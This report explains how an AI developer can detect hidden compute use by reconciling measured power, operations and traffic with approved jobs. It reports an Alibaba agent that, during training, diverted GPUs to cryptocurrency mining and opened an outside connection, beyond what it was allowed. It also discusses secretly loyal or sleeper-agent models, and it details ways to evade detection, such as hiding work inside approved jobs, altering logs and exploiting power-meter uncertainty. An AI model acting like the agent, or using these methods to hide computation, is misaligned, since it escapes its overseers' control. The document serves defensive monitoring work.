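# Detecting off-books compute use by matching power, chip counters, network traffic and attestation against approved jobs

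## What off-books compute use is and how it has been caught

Off-books compute use means training or running an AI model on an organisation's chips without an approved job that truthfully describes the work. For example, an engineer at an AI company might run a private copy of an unreleased model on servers the company believes are idle. This is a kind of insider misuse, and universities and government laboratories have had trouble with something similar on their supercomputers for more than a decade.

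A company usually tracks what its machines are doing with software that some of its own administrators can bypass. Researchers have therefore turned to other signals: the electricity servers draw, the counters built into their chips, the traffic on their network links, and attestation, a statement signed by hardware about which software or firmware a machine has loaded. Reconciliation means comparing these measurements with the use accounted for by the list of approved jobs, and the residual is any measured use that those jobs don't account for.

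Most of the experiments in this area date from 2026 and were designed for an outside inspector checking a company that may be lying. Here, the cheat is one employee, and the company is mostly honest and wants to find out. That makes some things easier, because the company can put meters where it likes, question its staff, and start from a largely accurate list of jobs. But the employee may also help maintain the machines that produce the evidence.

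### How a cluster runs its work

Companies train AI models on clusters, which are large groups of servers that work together. Each server typically holds eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. GPUs, also called accelerators or chips, are the processors on which developers train and run most AI models. Fast links connect the servers to one another and to shared storage, which holds the training data and the models.

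Because many people share the GPUs, they usually submit jobs instead of logging in to a server and starting work directly. A job is a program together with a request for computing resources, such as 64 GPUs for two days. A scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, puts the job in a queue, picks free servers, starts the program on them and stops it when its time runs out. It also logs the user, the servers, and the start and end times. If the company adds an approval and a stated purpose to each entry, the log becomes a job ledger, which records who ran each approved job, what they ran, on which chips, when and for what stated purpose. The purpose is the least reliable field because it is whatever the user typed.

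The scheduler is a program that relies on each server's operating system to start and stop processes. The operating system may run on top of a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Firmware, the code stored in the hardware components, runs beneath both. Most servers also have a management console, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets staff restart or reconfigure the machine remotely.

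Host access means administrator control of any of these layers. Someone with host access can run a program on the GPUs without sending a request to the scheduler, so the scheduler logs nothing. They may also be able to change the server's log files and its telemetry (the measurements a machine reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use), because both pass through software they control.

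A company cannot abolish host access, because somebody has to replace failed cards, update drivers and find out why a run has stalled. It can keep the group with access small, but the scheduler's log is least useful for detecting off-books use by the people in that group.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Training sets the numbers, called weights, that make up most of an AI model. A program feeds the model a batch of data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. The largest runs continue for weeks or months. A single GPU would take too long, so thousands share the work and exchange results at every step.

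Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, with far less data, to give it a new skill or change how it behaves. Fine-tuning a model of modest size may take only one server and a few hours. Inference is running a finished model to turn a prompt into an answer, without changing the model's weights. A copy of a large model may occupy one server or several, and its load rises and falls with the requests it receives.

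Reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of work. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the model is an agent, meaning it uses tools and runs code to complete tasks, the approved job includes running code that no human wrote or read beforehand.

Secretly training a leading model from scratch would take a large share of the company's machines for months, and colleagues waiting to use them would presumably notice. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, one eight-GPU server running for a full day uses 192 of 240,000 GPU-hours, or 0.08 per cent, which could be enough for a small fine-tuning run or a private copy of a model. These smaller uses seem more realistic for a lone employee, and they are also harder to detect.

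### Four forms of off-books use

The simplest form of off-books compute use is running a job that is missing from the record of approved jobs, on chips that should be idle. Typically, someone with host access starts the program on the chips directly. An unfalsified measurement of how busy the chips are would be enough to expose the job.

An approved job can also overrun, for example by holding 64 GPUs for four days when the company approved two, or by spreading to 96 GPUs. Many overruns are innocent, because runs crash and restart and engineers underestimate how long things take. If the scheduler granted the extra time, its log shows the overrun and the company needs no other signal. The company needs a measurement from outside the scheduler if someone with host access kept the program running after the scheduler recorded it as finished.

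A job with a false description is harder to detect. If an employee gets approval to test a model but fine-tunes one instead, the user, chips and hours all match the ledger, so comparing quantities reveals no discrepancy.

The remaining form of off-books use is running a second program inside an approved job. The approved work is real and accurately described, but the description omits the second program, which takes some of the job's GPUs or uses them when the approved work leaves them idle. Here too, the chip-hours match the approved job, though the approved work may run more slowly than it should.

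Counting chip-hours can therefore catch missing jobs and overruns, provided nobody has falsified the count. To catch a false description or a hidden second program, a company needs to tell one kind of computation from another, which is technically much harder. An employee who knows that the company counts hours has good reason to misdescribe a job or hide a second program.

### Why an insider would want hidden compute

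People steal GPU time because it is expensive and somebody else is paying for it. An employee of an AI developer might have other motives. They might want to use an unreleased model privately, without the filters and logs that apply to everyone else, because it may be more capable than anything on the market. They might also want to train a model that is secretly loyal to one person.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. They argue that exclusive access to such AI could give a few people an overwhelming advantage in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. A secretly loyal system would appear to serve the law and the public while advancing one person's interests, and it could pass on its loyalty if developers used it to build later systems. They note that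 researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, as a proof of concept.

Their argument only partly applies to a lone engineer. They see the greatest danger in leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and their scenarios depend on AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. A chief executive could probably get a secret run approved under a harmless description, and a ledger that only the company can inspect would then offer little protection. An engineer would find that harder and would need host access more. Either way, the training has to run on somebody's chips, and whoever runs it seems unlikely to record its true purpose in a ledger. One of Forethought's recommendations is that developers share information about how they use their compute.

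### Documented cases

The known cases are only those that someone discovered and made public. Nobody knows how many others there were, and the known ones probably overrepresent people who were greedy or careless. A case can show that a signal has worked once, but not how often it works.

A second difficulty with this evidence is that every case involved cryptocurrency mining, which means doing huge numbers of calculations in return for digital coins. Mining is a fair stand-in for hidden AI work because it keeps processors busy for long periods. But a miner has to exchange data with an outside network to be paid, while an employee who fine-tunes a model can leave the result on the company's own storage. The cases may therefore make network monitoring look more dependable than it would be against hidden training.

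In the oldest case, a researcher used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) at two universities to mine bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014). He claimed to have been running tests, but neither university had authorised any. Both noted that he had worked remotely and might have tried to conceal his activity, including by reaching one of the machines through a mirror site in Europe. The inspectors wrote only that they had received "reports" of the abuse, so how he was first detected is unknown.

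Six months later the NSF Office of Inspector General (2014) concluded that there was not enough evidence to establish criminal intent. It recommended that the NSF recover the costs and debar the researcher from federal funding for three years. His defence rested on what he said the computing was for, and it would have been harder to sustain if he had had to record that purpose in a ledger beforehand. The mining used at least 15 dollars of computer time for each dollar of bitcoin it produced. This did not deter him because he did not pay for the machines, so a company should not assume that an insider will avoid uses that make no economic sense.

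A contractor who mined cryptocurrency on supercomputers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is a closer example of the insider this report is concerned with, because his job gave him access to the systems he misused. CSIRO hired him in January 2018 for data archiving and software support, and police searched his home that March. He made about 9,400 Australian dollars and cost CSIRO at least 76,000, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* identifies the coin as Monero. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community.

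He was exposed when CSIRO detected "a serious impairment of its infrastructure" and called the police. This signal depends on how much compute the insider takes. If he had used only capacity that nobody else wanted, he might have impaired nothing, and a company with idle servers has plenty of such capacity.

Security staff at the Russian nuclear centre in Sarov reacted when an employee tried to connect a supercomputer to the internet, according to a statement from the centre's press service in RFE/RL's *Russian Nuclear Supercomputer 'Caught Mining Bitcoin'*. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) explains that the machine belonged to a special network that the centre keeps isolated from the internet. Any outside connection on such a network is suspicious. AI developers can rarely rely on this signal, because their clusters move data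 in and out all day for legitimate reasons.

The Sarov miners seem to have gone undetected for some time. A defence lawyer quoted by The Moscow Times said that his clients had written special software to avoid detection and mined some bitcoin before anyone caught them. The court dated the start of the scheme to May 2017, about nine months before the arrests became public. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) reports that the court's press service described unused work computers on the institute's local network, while other accounts describe a supercomputer. The two versions may refer to different stages of the same scheme. Courts convicted three men. One paid a fine of 450,000 rubles, roughly $7,000, and another received three years and three months in a penal colony, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist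 Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019).

A case at a school in Cohasset, Massachusetts, falls outside the definition because the suspect allegedly stole electricity, not computing time, but it still suggests something about power as a signal. Associated Press' *Police: Crypto mining operation found in school crawl space* (2023) reports that the town's facilities director found wires, temporary ducts and computers in a crawl space during a routine inspection in December 2021. Police later charged his assistant director, who had since resigned, and a judge issued a warrant when the man missed his court date. The equipment included eleven GPUs, and a police report cited in WBZ NewsRadio's *Cohasset man accused of running crypto mine in high school* put the stolen electricity at about $18,000 since April 2021. By the police account, the machines were found through the inspection, after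 months of extra consumption had not led anyone to the crawl space. A meter is of little use if nobody compares its readings with the building's expected consumption, or if the person best placed to compare them is the one under suspicion.

An AI agent, not a person, caused the most recent case. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an agent that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time.

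The team then matched the firewall's timestamps against system telemetry and the records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the model's logs contained the actions responsible. The agent had diverted GPUs to mining and had once opened a connection to an outside address through which someone could have reached the server from the internet. No prompt contained instructions to do either. This was a different program running inside an approved job, and the first warning had not come from the training curves that engineers monitor.

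Of these investigations, Alibaba's comes closest to reconciliation, because the team solved the case by comparing independent records. This worked because the logs on the training servers were intact. An employee with host access might have altered them, leaving the team with the firewall's alerts and little to connect them to. Developers also cannot count on their existing monitoring of AI agents to fill such gaps. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026) that the monitoring systems in use at leading AI companies had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

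## Matching measured use against the list of approved jobs

Reconciliation is a form of bookkeeping. A shopkeeper compares the cash in the till with the day's receipts, and an AI developer can compare the work its chips did with the work in its job ledger. The difference is the residual:

residual = measured use − use explained by the job ledger

A positive residual means the chips did work that is not recorded in the ledger. A negative one means approved jobs did less work than the ledger shows, which is common because people reserve more chips than they need. In a large cluster both occur at once and can cancel out. If an approved job leaves 50 of its GPU-hours unused while an unrecorded program takes 50 GPU-hours on other chips, the monthly totals agree. The company can prevent this cancellation by comparing each chip's measured use with the ledger hour by hour and adding up only the positive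 differences.

### What to count

A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Schedulers record GPU-hours, cloud companies bill by them, and an ordinary electricity meter can usually show whether a server was working. But an hour of heavy use and an hour of almost none count the same. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a research cluster, found that half of all jobs kept their GPUs' processing units less than 5 per cent busy on average. Such a job can account for every hour it reserved and still leave most of the chip free for other work.

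A company can measure energy with a meter that the server's own software cannot access, but energy is a poor guide to how much computing took place because a GPU also draws power while it waits. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded one GPU drawing about 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive, and about 35 watts with no program loaded. This difference is useful for detection, since a private copy of a model waiting for prompts on a supposedly empty chip would probably raise the reading.

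Operations, the individual additions and multiplications, are the most relevant measure for training, because engineers can calculate how many a given model needs. Electricity meters don't count operations, so an auditor has to infer them from something else, which adds error. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a chip may run at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its peak speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the code.

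### How much can stay unexplained

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal for checking AI chips against declared work, intended to help governments enforce rules on very large training runs. At random moments, firmware on each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each fingerprint. A fingerprint with no valid transcript would point to a hidden run.

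Sampling works well only for large training runs. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within a month, if each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average. For an owner of 1,000 chips, a run the size of GPT-3's would take 243 inspections a year, and one about thirty times larger would take seven. Shavit says the scheme does not cover small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing models. A company checking its own staff could read every chip's log instead of sampling. It would still need chips that refuse unauthorised firmware, which Shavit also proposes, because someone with host access might otherwise install a version that saves no fingerprints.

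*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a verifier could rule out a forbidden training run without accounting for every hour of chip use. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as many of the entries as possible. The verifier then subtracts the confirmed use from the total computation the chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, no such run can have taken place.

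How many hours are enough depends on the size of the violation. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 GPUs, which provide 7.2 million GPU-hours over 30 days. An employee secretly fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token, or piece of a word) on 1 billion tokens. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates training at six operations per active parameter per token, so the job needs 6×10^20 operations.

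Reflection AI's chips each have a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second, and its main training run averaged 18 per cent of that, or about 400 trillion. At this speed the secret job takes about 417 GPU-hours (for example, 64 GPUs for six and a half hours), which is about 0.006 per cent of the month's GPU-hours.

A training run of 10^25 operations would take 6.9 million GPU-hours at the same speed, or 96 per cent of the month. The company could rule out such a run that month by explaining only about 4 per cent of its GPU-hours, but to rule out the secret fine-tuning job it would need to explain more than 99.99 per cent. Scher and Thiergart's argument is sound for the treaties they had in mind, but it offers little protection against one employee running a small job.

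### Three ways to credit approved work

To reconcile measured operations with approved jobs, an auditor has to decide how much computing each job should have involved. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this in an appendix. They distinguish model operations, which the task strictly requires, from hardware operations, which also include any that the chip repeats. Training often repeats operations because storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. Model utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into model operations, and hardware utilisation is the share that goes into all operations.

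**Assuming efficient code.** The auditor counts the hours in which chips were active and credits each job with the hours it would have needed if it had run well:

GPU-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed model utilisation)

The auditor assumes high utilisation so that nobody can pass off spare hours as slow code, but this also makes honest projects with slow code look suspicious. Baker and colleagues write that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent utilisation. Reflection AI averaged 18 per cent in its main run and reported 7.7 per cent for a later stage that used very long documents. An auditor who assumed 50 per cent would explain only 36 per cent of the main run's computing hours, leaving a residual of 64 per cent even if the project were entirely honest.

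A company auditing itself can avoid this problem by using the efficiency of similar jobs it ran last month. It should then investigate any job that runs much slower than those. Many of these will have a software fault.

**Estimating operations from power.** Here the auditor multiplies the energy a chip drew in each interval by the number of operations it can perform per joule, adds up the results, and compares the total with:

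hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

The most cautious choice is to set the ratio at 1, which gives no credit for repeated operations. Scher and Thiergart describe a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5×10^25, because they repeated many steps. With a ratio of 1, a third of the measured operations are unexplained, and a dishonest developer could hide undeclared work in that gap. An honest company can look up which of its jobs repeat steps. Reflection AI, for example, used no recomputation in its main training run but a great deal in reinforcement learning on long documents.

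The conversion from joules to operations is harder to estimate because it varies with number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. One power reading may therefore fit several workloads. The error in this conversion largely determines the hidden-compute bound, which is the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power reading cannot rule out.

**Matching physical signatures.** The auditor counts an hour as explained only if the chip's power draw or network traffic followed the pattern expected of the approved job. Of the three methods, this seems the most promising for exposing a false description, since a job can take the right number of hours and still have the wrong pattern. Baker and colleagues worry most that someone might run a job in fewer hours while preserving its signature. They call for research on whether this is possible and, if so, which extra measurements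 would defeat it. A company can learn the patterns of its approved jobs more easily than a foreign inspector can, because it can run the jobs itself and record them.

Auditors can combine signature matching with either of the other methods. All three still depend on an accurate declaration of the approved work, which auditors might confirm by re-running part of that work.

### Honest causes of a residual

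Crashes account for much of the discrepancy that arises without any cheating. Reflection AI trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours, and 77 per cent of that time went into steps that it kept in the final training run. The other 740,000 GPU-hours, approximately, went into detecting failures, restarting, redoing lost work, and 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for other purposes. The run recovered from 103 interruptions, with a median time to resume training of 9.7 minutes. Leaving 6,144 GPUs idle for that long uses up about 990 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the secret job in the invented example.

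Whether these losses appear in the books depends on the unit of measurement. If the ledger shows the run holding its GPUs throughout, the GPU-hours balance, and the company sees the crashes only when it compares operations. The losses also change over time. Reflection AI's engineers installed a batch of fixes before the last fifth of the run, and the productive share rose from 73.2 to 92.3 per cent. After that, an allowance for crashes based on the earlier weeks would have been far too large.

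Other large clusters have similar trouble. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from ByteDance, which detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 without an explicit fault signal on 9,600 GPUs in three months. ByteDance still kept 97 per cent of its training time productive. *Mycroft* (2025) describes failures in which training halts without an obvious alert, so GPUs may sit idle until somebody notices.

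Some chips are idle because the scheduler cannot use them. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters in which whole GPUs stood unused because they were scattered across machines, lacked matching CPUs or were reserved. In a company that is short of chips, though, unallocated GPUs may account for little of the unused capacity. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructed the power use of a large AI fleet and attributed only 1.58 per cent of its computing power draw to unallocated GPUs, against 67.35 per cent to allocated GPUs and 31.07 per cent to the servers around them. These figures are modelled, not metered, but they suggest that most of the unused capacity in a busy fleet is inside approved jobs.

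Lei and colleagues come closest to fully reconciling a real cluster's power use with its jobs. They recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days and matched the readings with the scheduler's records. The GPUs used 74,491 kilowatt-hours, of which 93 per cent went to users' jobs and 7 per cent was used while chips were unallocated or had no program loaded. In jobs of two hours or more, no program was loaded for 24 per cent of the GPU time, and a program was loaded but did almost nothing for another 15 per cent.

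The study was about wasted energy. It discarded readings that it could not reliably attribute to a job, and it let users opt out of data collection. An investigator would have to change both practices, because off-books use might well be among the readings left out. The measurements also came from software on the servers, which someone with host access could alter.

Small jobs are harder to predict than large ones. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster devoted to developing language models, found that large jobs kept their GPUs busy, while small ones spent most of their time at low utilisation. A lone employee's project would probably resemble the small jobs, and the company knows least about what is normal for those.

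Use caused by maintenance is harder to verify. Technicians run test programs on repaired servers, often outside the scheduler, and these keep chips busy without any user's job to explain them. The company can account for this use by giving maintenance its own ledger entries, with a start time, an end time and a list of chips. But the people who would write those entries also have host access, so an entry is more convincing if it matches a repair ticket that somebody else opened.

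### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear plants have kept accounts of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses the term "material unaccounted for" (MUF) for the difference between the stock in a plant's books and the stock its operator actually measures:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

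PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20, ships 30 and then measures 89 in stock, its MUF is 1 kilogram.

Plants that handle material only as separate, countable items should have zero material unaccounted for (MUF), and the IAEA treats any other result as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Plants that process material in bulk should expect a non-zero MUF, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects the error in the whole balance to have a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25 per cent at a separate waste store.

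A plant also needs to know when a discrepancy is large enough to act on. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an alarm threshold as a quantity fixed in advance and calculated from the measurement error and the desired chance of detecting a given loss. Another US rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the plants it covers to take a physical inventory at least every nine months and reconcile the books within 60 days. They must report any discrepancy that exceeds three times its standard error and also passes a second test. They must also report the standard error itself if it exceeds 0.125 per cent of the active inventory, so a plant can't avoid reporting by measuring poorly. A further rule on FindLaw lets a plant close an alarm once it finds a clerical error or another identifiable cause, or shows that no material was lost.

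A company could copy much of this procedure, especially fixing the threshold before anyone has seen the residual. But the bulk method would miss too much secret use. If the invented company could account for its 7.2 million GPU-hours as precisely as an enrichment plant accounts for uranium, the standard error would be 14,400 GPU-hours. An alarm set at three times that would go off at 43,200 GPU-hours, and an employee could run a hundred secret fine-tuning jobs in a month without triggering it.

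Item accounting is a better model. When the ledger lists a GPU as empty, its expected use is zero, so 64 such GPUs working for six and a half hours stand out however large the cluster is. But checking 10,000 GPUs every hour requires 7.2 million comparisons in a 720-hour month. If measurement errors followed a normal distribution and the company investigated every reading more than three standard errors too high, it would face almost 10,000 false alarms a month. It could reduce that number by acting only when several chips are busy together or one chip is busy for hours, but it would then miss the shortest jobs.

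Inspectors can recount a plant's uranium, but nobody can recount GPU-hours after they have been used. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to an ambiguous finding by having the plant's stock counted again, which is slow and expensive but possible. If a compute meter was off or someone altered its readings, the evidence is lost unless the job left something else behind, such as a file of model weights. Compute accounting therefore depends on continuous measurement and on records that nobody can later change undetected.

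Another difference from plutonium accounting is that someone can use an approved job for an unapproved purpose without changing any total, whereas stealing plutonium from a container makes the container lighter.

### Which forms leave a residual

The table applies the three units to the four forms of off-books use, assuming that the measurements are genuine and the company checks each chip separately.

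| Form of off-books use | GPU-hours | Energy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job missing from the ledger | The whole job | Everything above idle power | The whole job, within the error of the estimate |
| Overrun of an approved job | The extra hours or chips | The extra energy | The extra operations, within the error of the estimate |
| False description | None | Only if the described job should have drawn a different amount | Only if the described job needed a different amount |
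| Second program inside an approved job | None | Perhaps a small excess | Too much work for the job, or too little approved work for its hours |

In the invented example, suppose the employee starts the fine-tuning job directly on 64 GPUs that the ledger lists as empty. The residual is 417 GPU-hours, which can be traced to particular chips at a particular time. A job that runs past its approval is nearly as easy to identify, provided the ledger records when the approval ended as well as when the job stopped.

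If the employee instead books the 417 GPU-hours as model testing, measured energy use or operation counts could reveal the false entry only if the ledger contained a forecast of what the testing should have used. Small experimental jobs are hard to forecast well, and the employee would supply the forecast.

A second program run inside an approved job is hard to find because the slowdown it causes can be smaller than the normal variation in efficiency. Suppose the employee hides the same work inside an approved job of 10,000 GPU-hours and slows that job by about 4 per cent. Reflection AI's efficiency was 21 per cent of peak when training ran steadily and 18 per cent when the slow periods after restarts were included, a drop of about one-seventh without any misconduct. Alibaba's ROME agent would have posed the same difficulty, because the GPUs it diverted to mining belonged to an approved training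 run.

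## How much hidden computation a power meter leaves possible

To count operations with an electricity meter, an auditor has to know how much energy each operation used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation someone could hide by exploiting uncertainty about that number. The study assumed a perfect power sensor, separate from the monitored machine and its software, and measured the remaining uncertainty on NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU. It found that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden work. In the worst case, the bound allows more hidden operations than the chip could perform in the declared number format if it did nothing else.

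In the treaty setting, an operator runs the machines and declares some work, and a verifier wants to know whether the meter reading is consistent with additional, undeclared work.

### From watts to operations

A chip's power draw has two parts:

P = r × F + P0

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation uses. P0 is the overhead, the power the chip draws when it performs no operations. Engineers usually give r in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each draw 1 watt.

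Suppose a chip has an overhead of 80 watts. It draws 280 watts whether it performs 100 trillion operations per second at 2 pJ each or 200 trillion at 1 pJ each. Someone who knows only the power can't tell which happened, although the second case involves twice as much computation. Measuring for longer would average out random noise in the meter, but it would not separate the two cases.

The energy per operation varies because of how chips compute. Their circuits store small amounts of electrical charge, and it takes energy to switch them:

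r = α × (C ÷ n) × V²

C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, n is the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed does not appear in the formula because a faster clock raises power and the number of operations in the same proportion, but it still has an indirect effect because chips generally need a higher voltage to run faster.

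### Why the energy per operation varies

Number format made the most difference to energy use in the A100 tests. The formats fp32, fp16 and int8 store a number in 32, 16 and 8 bits, and shorter numbers need less circuitry. With everything else equal, Kimpson and colleagues found that the format that used the most energy typically used 13.5 times as much per operation as the one that used the least. Newer chips also draw less power with shorter formats. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), a Blackwell chip running a small test program drew about 17 watts in a 4-bit format and about 46 watts in 8-bit formats.

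Power draw also depends on the data being processed. Circuits use energy when bits change from 0 to 1 or back, so multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which an A100 drew 67 per cent more power and ran about 4 per cent slower when multiplying matrices of random values than when multiplying matrices of the same size with fixed values. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) gives changing bits as the likely explanation for such differences. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, data values typically changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88.

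The energy per operation also depends on where the chip fetches its numbers from. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes that an H100, the A100's successor, uses 0.52 pJ for an arithmetic operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit it moves to or from its main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number would then use as much energy as about 360 operations. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, which spreads that energy over many operations, and in the A100 tests memory location changed the energy per operation by only 4 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory.

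The researchers could not measure the effect of voltage because the cluster they used did not let them fix the clock speed, so they estimated it. Voltages on modern chips vary by roughly 10 per cent either way, and energy use rises with the square of the voltage, so the highest setting should use about 1.5 times as much energy per operation as the lowest.

Across the 60 tested combinations of number format, data and memory location, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ, for int8 multiplication of zeros, to 19.5 pJ, for fp32 multiplication of numbers designed to change as many bits as possible. An inspector who knew only the work's power draw could therefore be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of almost 25.

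### How much energy is available for hidden work

Over an observation period of T seconds, the meter records a total energy E, which has three components:

E = r_dec × N_dec + r_hid × N_hid + E0

N_dec is the number of declared operations and N_hid the number of hidden ones. The average energy per operation is r_dec for declared work and r_hid for hidden work, and E0 is the overhead energy. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran, so the verifier knows N_dec. About the energy terms, the verifier knows only that r_dec lies between r_low and r_high, E0 lies between E0_low and E0_high, and each hidden operation uses at least r_min.

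Honest work could have used as much as r_high × N_dec + E0_high. The verifier can't raise an alarm below that level without sometimes accusing an honest operator. But the same declared work might have used only r_low × N_dec + E0_low, and the operator could spend the difference on something else:

spare energy = (r_high − r_low) × N_dec + (E0_high − E0_low)

Dividing the spare energy by r_min gives the largest number of hidden operations that would go unnoticed. To turn this into a share of the chip's capacity, divide again by N_max, the number of operations the chip could perform in T seconds at its peak speed in the declared format. If h is the share of that capacity used by the declared work (N_dec ÷ N_max), and ΔE0 is the width of the overhead range (E0_high − E0_low), the energy cap is:

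β_en(h) = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_min + ΔE0 ÷ (r_min × N_max)

The first term grows with declared work, because every declared operation adds some uncertainty about how much energy it should have used. A verifier can shrink this term by learning more about the declared work. Raising r_min is harder, because nobody declares the format or data of a hidden program.

### The capacity cap and the worst case

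Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work that uses a share h of the chip's capacity takes at least that share of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If the hidden work uses a faster number format, the chip can fit more operations into the time that remains. The capacity cap is therefore:

(1 − h) × γ

γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden format divided by its peak speed in the declared format. An A100 peaks at 624 trillion operations per second in int8 and 312 trillion in fp16, so γ is 2 for int8 work hidden beside declared fp16 work.

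Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the hidden-compute bound is the smaller of the two:

β(h) = min[β_en(h), (1 − h) × γ]

The energy cap rises as the chip does more declared work, and the capacity cap falls. The bound is largest where they meet. If s is the multiplier of h in the energy cap, (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_min, and b is its second term, ΔE0 ÷ (r_min × N_max), then the meeting point h* and the worst case β* are:

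h* = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)

β* = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

These formulas apply when b is smaller than γ. Otherwise, the overhead alone provides enough energy to fill an idle chip with hidden work, and the worst case is γ.

The bound can exceed 1 because it expresses hidden operations as a fraction of the chip's capacity in the declared format. It may also overstate what a cheat could achieve, since it assumes the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work all at once. Kimpson and colleagues don't show that a real chip can combine all three. For a security guarantee, overstating what a cheat could achieve is safer than understating it.

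### What the A100 measurements showed

For declared work in fp16, the measured energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. This assumes the verifier can independently confirm the format.

To estimate overhead, the researchers measured the power draw of an idle A100 in conditions from a cold start to just after heavy work. Readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Allowing for a 5 per cent error in the chip's energy counter widened the range to 41.2 watts. They used the highest reading even though the chip soon cooled, because a verifier would not know which idle state the chip was in.

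To measure how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers ran a fixed amount of fp16 work in a ten-second window, added varying amounts of a second computation, and calculated how much the window's total energy rose with each added operation. This excludes the overhead that the chip would have drawn anyway. Each added operation took about 0.53 pJ in int8 and 0.77 pJ in fp16. To allow for statistical error, they used slightly lower figures, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ.

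With these values, the worst case for int8 work hidden beside fp16 work is β* = 1.16, when the declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The calculation is easier to follow in watts:

- Declared work at 42 per cent of 312 trillion operations per second is about 131 trillion operations per second.
- Uncertainty of 1.09 pJ about each of these operations (2.19 − 1.10) amounts to about 143 watts.
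- The overhead range adds 41 watts, which brings the unexplained power to about 184 watts.
- At 0.51 pJ each, 184 watts would pay for about 361 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's fp16 capacity.

The real limit is probably lower, because the bound uses the chip's published peak speeds, which Kimpson and colleagues could not reach in their own tests. With the speeds they did reach, the worst case falls to 0.91, or to 0.66 if the hidden work has to use fp16. The fp16 figure may be more relevant to hidden training, because they consider int8 unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch.

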